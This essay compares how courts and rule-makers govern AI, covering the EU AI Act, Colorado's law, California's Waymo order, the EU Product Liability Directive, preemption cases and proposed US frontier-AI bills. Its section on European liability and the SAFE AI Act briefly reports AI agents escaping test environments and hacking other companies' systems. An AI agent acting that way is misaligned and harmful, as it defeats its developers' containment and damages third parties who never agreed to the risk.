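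European lawmakers have moved faster on other parts of the Act. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 amendments also ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (2026), and reached a deal in May. The ban was due to apply from December, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But if a developer did not intend its system to make such images, the ban depends on whether the developer had "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and courts may have to define those words.

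### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's governor signed one of the first broad American laws on AI in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30 (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, so the 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the original law's regulation of "high-risk" systems and focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

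Enforcement may start later because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to LawFuel (2026), a court order has paused enforcement of both versions. xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask for an injunction, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on that request. If the state finished its rules on January 1, xAI could file as late as January 29, and the state would then have to wait for the ruling. Colorado will have taken at least 31 months to get from its first AI law to an enforceable requirement, and the lawsuit will account for part of any further delay.

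### An order against one company

Officials can act much faster when they already have power over a particular company. On November 11, 2026, about a year after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, although the order covered only California.

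California could do this because driverless car companies need the state's permission to operate. It did not have to prove that the cars had a design defect or wait for someone to get hurt. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If that is right, a negligence lawsuit would have failed at the outset for lack of harm.

But the order applies to one company and does not specify how reliably a car must recognize a closed road. Acting quickly also has risks. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. The overall figure doesn't show whether this holds on freeways, but if it does, sending passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents.

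| System | Start of wide use | First requirement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for mixed DNA | About 2009 | Courts broadly expected laboratories to validate it themselves by 2021 | About 12 years |
| Idaho's care formula | 2011 budget cuts | A 2016 ruling required regular testing | Almost 5 years |
| Hiring software in the EU | Before April 2021 | High-risk duties from December 2027 | More than 6½ years |
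| Chatbots in the EU | November 2022 | Duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | 2 years, 8 months |
| Chatbots in US courts | November 2022 | No binding ruling on design | More than 4 years so far |
| Waymo's freeway rides | November 2025 | California's order of November 2026 | About 1 year |

Neither courts nor rule-makers are reliably faster. The EU was able to regulate the models behind chatbots relatively soon, partly because it had begun work on the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and California already had a permit system. Lawmakers who started from scratch when a product appeared would probably take about as long as the courts. For example, after three years of study, the proposed evidence rule on machine output was still more than three years from taking effect.

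### How many models appear during one lawsuit

AI companies release new models much faster than courts or rule-makers can respond. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already available in September, and by November 17 Epoch AI was comparing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Fable 5.2.

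Many of these releases are variants of the same model, so counting them all exaggerates how quickly a ruling goes out of date. Major generations are a better measure. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had released GPT-6 by September 2026, about 13 months later. At that rate, two or three generations would pass during the 34 months a typical federal case takes to reach an appellate decision.

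The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns GPT-4o, the model their son used. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the family sued in August 2025. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, and had reached GPT-6.2 by the time the lawsuit was about 15 months old. A ruling on a setting found only in GPT-4o would now come too late to change that product.

### Requirements that outlast a model

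A ruling can remain useful after the model is gone if it concerns how to test a system or what records to keep, like the requirement that laboratories validate DNA software themselves. The benefit could be large. Suppose a ruling arrives 57 months after a type of chatbot comes into wide use, as in the earlier estimate. If developers abandon that type after four years, a ruling on its architecture arrives nine months too late. If a requirement about testing stays relevant for 12 years, it still has more than seven years of use ahead of it. (The four and 12 years are invented.)

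But tests can also go out of date. If the chatbot in the painkiller example could order medicine and manage a patient's prescriptions for weeks, the developer's 500 single questions would miss most of what could go wrong. A requirement to test the system under the conditions in which people will use it would still apply, but it is much less specific than a list of 500 questions. Judges who want a ruling to last will usually have to leave more for engineers to work out.

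Record-keeping requirements are easier to make both specific and lasting. A court could expect a developer to keep each version it released, with that version's test results and a list of later changes. Engineers can follow that requirement without further guidance, and it would remain useful for almost any future system. Such records would also have exposed the function that New York's laboratory added to its DNA software after validation.

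Frequent releases still make testing difficult. If a thorough validation study takes two months, a developer that releases four models in seven weeks will have replaced the first one before the study ends. The developer could test only the changes that might affect safety, but someone would have to decide which ones those are. The EU faces the same problem with its exemption for systems whose design has not significantly changed.

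### Changes before any precedent

Developers and governments often respond to a lawsuit long before it produces a precedent. The fastest formal tool is a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires anyone seeking one in federal court to show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, and that fairness and the public interest favor it.

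Benefit cuts suit this test well because a person who goes without care for two years cannot get those years back. The Arkansas plaintiffs won their temporary order under similar state rules, more than a year before the trial court's 2018 ruling. A family that sues after a death has a harder time meeting the test, since the worst harm has already happened and the remedy is usually money. The Supreme Court also held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to protect the people who sued, though many people can sometimes sue together as a class.

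An early ruling can matter even if no other court has to follow it. Seven months after Garcia sued, the judge in Florida let most of her claims continue, so her lawyers could expect to demand the company's internal documents. Other developers' lawyers could see that similar claims might also get past this stage. That makes later lawsuits more expensive to fight and gives developers a reason to change the features at issue.

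Sometimes a company changes its product before any ruling, as OpenAI did when it added parental controls. To separate the effect of a lawsuit from the effects of publicity and pressure from regulators, researchers would need to compare sued developers with similar ones that were not sued, tracking their products before and after the lawsuit. They would also need to examine changes the public can't see, such as those to internal testing, because a company worried about its reputation might add a parental control sooner than it improves its testing.

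Lawsuits can also change what governments do. In Colorado, xAI's challenge put enforcement on hold before the judge ruled on an injunction. A state that expects a well-funded company to sue may choose a weaker rule or none.

Developers can reverse changes they made under pressure more easily than changes the law requires. A developer that adds a safeguard during a lawsuit can usually remove it once the case settles, unless the settlement or a law forbids it.

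## What rules written in advance add to case law

A rule written in advance applies to every developer of a certain kind of system, including those nobody has sued. Its effects are easiest to see in how developers test a system before release. Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The EU's AI Act classifies such software as high-risk, so new systems of this kind must meet its testing requirements from December 2027. If the software ranks a heart attack as minor and the caller dies, the family might also sue.

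### One test under two kinds of law

Under the AI Act, the developer must:

- test the software before selling it, against metrics and error thresholds chosen beforehand
- use test data that adequately represent the people who will call
- look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights
- reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions
- keep dated and signed test reports for ten years.

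None of these duties sets a maximum error rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer allows the software to rank at most 2 percent of life-threatening calls as minor. The developer tests it on 1,000 recordings of such calls, and it ranks 15 of them, or 1.5 percent, as minor. Eight of those errors are among the 100 calls made through an interpreter, and seven are among the other 900. The software meets the threshold even though its error rate is about ten times as high for callers with an interpreter. The Act requires the developer to look for such a gap and deal with it appropriately, but the developer decides what is appropriate unless an official objects.

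Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. The first one, on quality management, doesn't limit how many calls the software may get wrong. Later standards may be more exact, but one that covers emergency calls, exam grading and hiring can hardly set a single error rate for all three. Rules can be much more precise when the hazard is narrow and well understood. The American standard for frontal crashes, for example, specifies the car's speed, the barrier and the maximum forces on the dummy.

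An American court would start from the caller who died. The family's lawyers could demand the test reports and find the eight missed calls. Their expert might testify that a careful developer would have sent interpreted calls straight to a human dispatcher. If the family won and an appeals court upheld the verdict, its opinion might require developers to investigate any large gap they find between groups of callers. That requirement would be more specific than "appropriate" accuracy, but it wouldn't set a maximum error rate either.

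| | EU AI Act | American court after a death |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must test | Accuracy, robustness and bias, using representative data | Whatever a careful developer would have tested |
| Acceptable error rate | The developer chooses it, and officials may object | The jury decides whether this design was acceptable |
| Who can see the results | Officials | The two sides, their experts and sometimes the public |
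| Who must comply | Everyone who sells such systems in the EU | The defendant, and others as far as the precedent extends |
| Consequence | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or removal from the market | Compensation for the family |

### Harms, records and mistakes

The Act's testing duty applies even if nobody can prove an injury. If the software ranks calls made through an interpreter slightly too low, ambulances might arrive a few minutes late for thousands of people, and hardly any of them could prove that the delay harmed them. Shavell identified harm of this kind as a reason to prefer regulation. But the Act's strictest duties cover only the uses on its list, which does not include a general chatbot that tells someone to ignore chest pain. Negligence law is not limited to listed uses.

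Developers of emergency-call software also assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. The Act covers all of them, but how many carry out a serious test will therefore depend on how often officials check.

Officials can demand the developer's documents and test data, and in some circumstances its source code. They must keep much of this confidential, so other developers and injured people may learn little from an inspection. An American lawsuit can make more of the evidence public, but only if the developer made records and the case doesn't settle.

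Europe has a clear advantage in consistency. The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member countries, and one court has the final say on what it means, although national officials may enforce it unevenly. An American developer can face a different liability rule in each state.

Neither system is clearly better at correcting mistakes. A badly written rule misdirects every developer at once, but officials can revise it without waiting for someone to sue. For example, the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and withdraw official status from a poor standard. Judges have to wait for a suitable case, but they can depart from an earlier ruling that fits the new facts badly. Legislators also revise rules for reasons unrelated to engineering, as when the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

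### What breaking or following a rule proves in court

A written rule can supply specifics that negligence law lacks. Under negligence per se, a person who breaks a safety law without an excuse is automatically careless. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied this to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the lights the law required. A jury didn't have to consider whether a careful driver would have used lights.

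The law must aim to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner had ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a customer's sheep washed overboard. The customer lost because the rule's purpose was to stop disease from spreading. Similarly, a law that requires developers to report test results to an agency might not help an injured person if its only purpose is to inform officials.

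Suppose a state required developers to test emergency-call software on interpreted calls so that patients get prompt treatment. A family suing a developer that skipped the test would not need an expert to argue that the test was worthwhile. The family would still have to prove that testing would have led the developer to change the software and that the change would have saved the caller. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of carelessness, while California presumes carelessness and lets the defendant rebut the presumption.

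Hurwitz and Lu found that courts treat compliance with a rule mainly as evidence, so following a rule usually helps a developer less than breaking one hurts it. A legislature can give compliance more weight by creating a rebuttable presumption, as the Texas law that Cuéllar cites does for designs that meet federal safety regulations. An injured person can defeat that presumption by showing that the regulations did not adequately protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator. The second exception would be especially useful for AI because a developer would have to tell officials what its tests found to keep its protection.

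Article 40 of the AI Act creates a different kind of presumption. A high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers (quoted in Hurwitz and Lu). This presumption applies to compliance with the Act and not to damages, so the company could satisfy regulators and still have to compensate the caller's family.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

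Under the doctrine of preemption, American federal law overrides conflicting state law, sometimes including the state law that lets an injured person sue. Whether it blocks such a lawsuit depends heavily on the federal statute, as two Supreme Court cases about medical products show.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a surgeon was using it to open Charles Riegel's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter under its strictest procedure, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. The federal law on devices forbids states to impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that this ban covers duties under state injury law, so Riegel could not argue that the approved design was unsafe. It reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients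 it helped. People can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal requirements.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost much of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug caused gangrene. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger. But the law on drugs has no clause like the one for devices, and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The Court upheld her $6.7 million award in a 6–3 decision.

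Even a safety rule that gives manufacturers a choice can block lawsuits and so limit what courts can require. In 1984, the government ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints but deliberately let them choose between airbags and automatic belts. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 car argued that it should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that her claim was blocked because it conflicted with the choice the government had allowed.

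Preemption is easiest to defend when officials have examined the same design choice that the lawsuit attacks. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a device that had gone through only a limited FDA review. In such reviews, which averaged 20 hours, the FDA mainly checked whether a device resembled an older one. By that logic, a developer that had assessed its own software would have a weak claim to protection from lawsuits.

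### Europe's new product liability law

The EU is also changing the rules that apply after an injury. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985, and member countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly treats software as a product, which settles a question American courts are still debating. As in American products liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless.

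The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company refuses to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
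- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A further presumption applies to complex products. If proof remains excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. It can likewise presume that the defect caused the injury. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

Some European courts demand much more than proof that a defect is likely. German judges, for example, normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so the presumption could decide a case there. It may seem circular under the ordinary American burden of proof, which a person already meets by showing that a defect is likely.

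The Directive and the AI Act should work well together. The Act requires the developer of the emergency-call software to test it and keep the reports, and the Directive lets the family obtain them. The family could point to the eight missed calls out of 100 without having to explain how the model works. If the developer had done nothing about those missed calls, the family could also point to the Act's requirements.

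The Directive still leaves a large gap. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A job applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejected cannot claim compensation under it. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove under national laws on fault. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

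Since the withdrawal, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) has reported renewed calls for liability rules after incidents involving AI agents, including harm done during testing. The Directive applies to products on the market, so it would be poorly suited to an agent that escaped from a laboratory before its developer sold it.

### American bills that combine the two

Several American proposals from late 2026 would also combine advance rules with lawsuits. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three leading bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

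- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organizations for the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organizations, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

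The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer could therefore be liable to a company whose systems its AI agent broke into during a test, even if the developer had not yet sold the agent. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, complains of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies.

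If developers are liable even when they took care, this clause would produce few rulings on design, like other forms of strict liability. If taking care is a defense, courts would have to examine the developer's precautions in each dispute. A clause that covers only third parties would not help the user of a chatbot, who would still depend on ordinary injury law.

Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has also drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, deals with testing more directly. It lists the adequacy of testing before release among the factors that help a court decide whether a frontier model is defective. Courts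 would have to examine testing in every such case, but they would still have to decide what testing is adequate.

The three leading bills would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. This is a recent change. A House draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September paired a similar override with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

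After *Riegel*, the wording of such an override matters a great deal. If Congress barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on how developers test AI, a court might conclude that families could no longer sue over inadequate testing. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball tries to avoid this in a draft statute. He objects to a patchwork of state rules on model design, training and testing, which he says hurts startups and open-source projects, but his draft expressly preserves states' common law.

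### The promised auditors

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the administration to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

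A company that broke this promise would not be negligent per se, because the accord is not a law. State officials might accuse it of deceiving the public if it had advertised the audits. The audit reports could also matter in later lawsuits. If an auditor warned a company in January that its tests did not cover long conversations and a user came to harm in June, the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. This risk gives companies a reason to choose undemanding auditors or keep the audit questions narrow.

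In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government must set the safety standards. Under a legal duty, companies could not choose to leave their systems unexamined. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objects that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. If so, a law could force companies to buy audits that are not informative.

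### Review before release and lawsuits afterward

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Catherine Sharkey makes the most developed argument for using both advance rules and case law. She would regulate AI much as the United States regulates drugs and medical devices, with strict official review before release and products liability afterward. Her main reason is that review and liability each produce information the other needs.

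Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one such reaction (1 − 0.9999^3,000). Once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have had the reaction. Even a careful regulator will probably miss this danger in advance, and afterward the company usually knows more than the regulator does. Sharkey quotes the Supreme Court, which observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that "state tort suits uncover unknown drug hazards." The company can report a newly discovered hazard to the regulator, which can then tighten its requirements for everyone.

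Sharkey adds that a manufacturer can be liable for a product even after others have changed it. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that manufacturers of bare metal ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that someone else added later. She infers that the developer of an image generator might have to warn people or add safeguards once it learns that others are retraining the model to make abusive images. Approving the original model in advance would not deal with that danger.

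Drugs are a better example for Sharkey's proposal than devices. *Riegel* blocks most design claims over the devices that the FDA reviews most strictly, so lawsuits contribute much less information about them. To get the benefits Sharkey describes, Congress would have to preserve injury claims when it created an approval system for AI. Confidential settlements, such as Character.AI's with Megan Garcia, are another obstacle because the regulator may never see the documents that a company's lawyers handed over.

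AI models also change more often than drugs. If approval covered only one version, each update would need a new review, but approving all later versions would mean approving software that didn't exist yet. The FDA partly solves this problem for AI in medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application. This works best when the product does one defined job, such as reading X-rays, and would be harder to apply to a general chatbot.

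Sharkey sees products liability as a temporary strategy while the country lacks rules written in advance, because it can protect people and help regulators learn about the risks. That is a good reason not to block lawsuits early, but this strategy doesn't help with dangers too serious to learn about from the first accident.

### Early rules, poor designs and large companies

Dickinson's objection that legislators know too little to write good rules is stronger when the technology is new. Hurwitz and Lu suggest that AI is historically unusual because standards have come before much experience with accidents. In most industries, competing designs came first, and standards were later based on what had worked. Hurwitz and Lu also warn that a standard can hold back technologies that don't fit it.

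The AI Act partly avoids this danger because its testing duties leave the system's design open. But Article 40 gives developers a strong reason to use the official test. The developer of the emergency-call software could invent a better test, but would then have to show officials that it meets the Act's requirements. Many companies will probably choose the official test even if their engineers consider it inferior.

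A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument for strict liability, saying that AI companies should ask how to make their systems safe, and not just which boxes to check to satisfy a state's attorney general. A company that expects to pay for every injury has reason to go beyond the official test, but one that expects to escape most lawsuits may do less than the test requires. In that case, even a mediocre checklist could prevent some injuries.

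Fixed compliance costs also favor large companies. If testing and audits cost $3 million a year, that is 0.03 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 30 percent for one that earns $10 million. The original FRONTIER Act tried to limit this effect by varying its duties with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Exempting small developers lets them compete, but their products can also cause serious harm, such as when emergency-call software misses a heart attack.

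Large companies may also try to write weak rules. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could forestall stricter regulation later. The draft is evidence that a leading developer wanted to influence the rules, but not that it succeeded, since the three main bills in December were all more demanding than the draft as critics described it.
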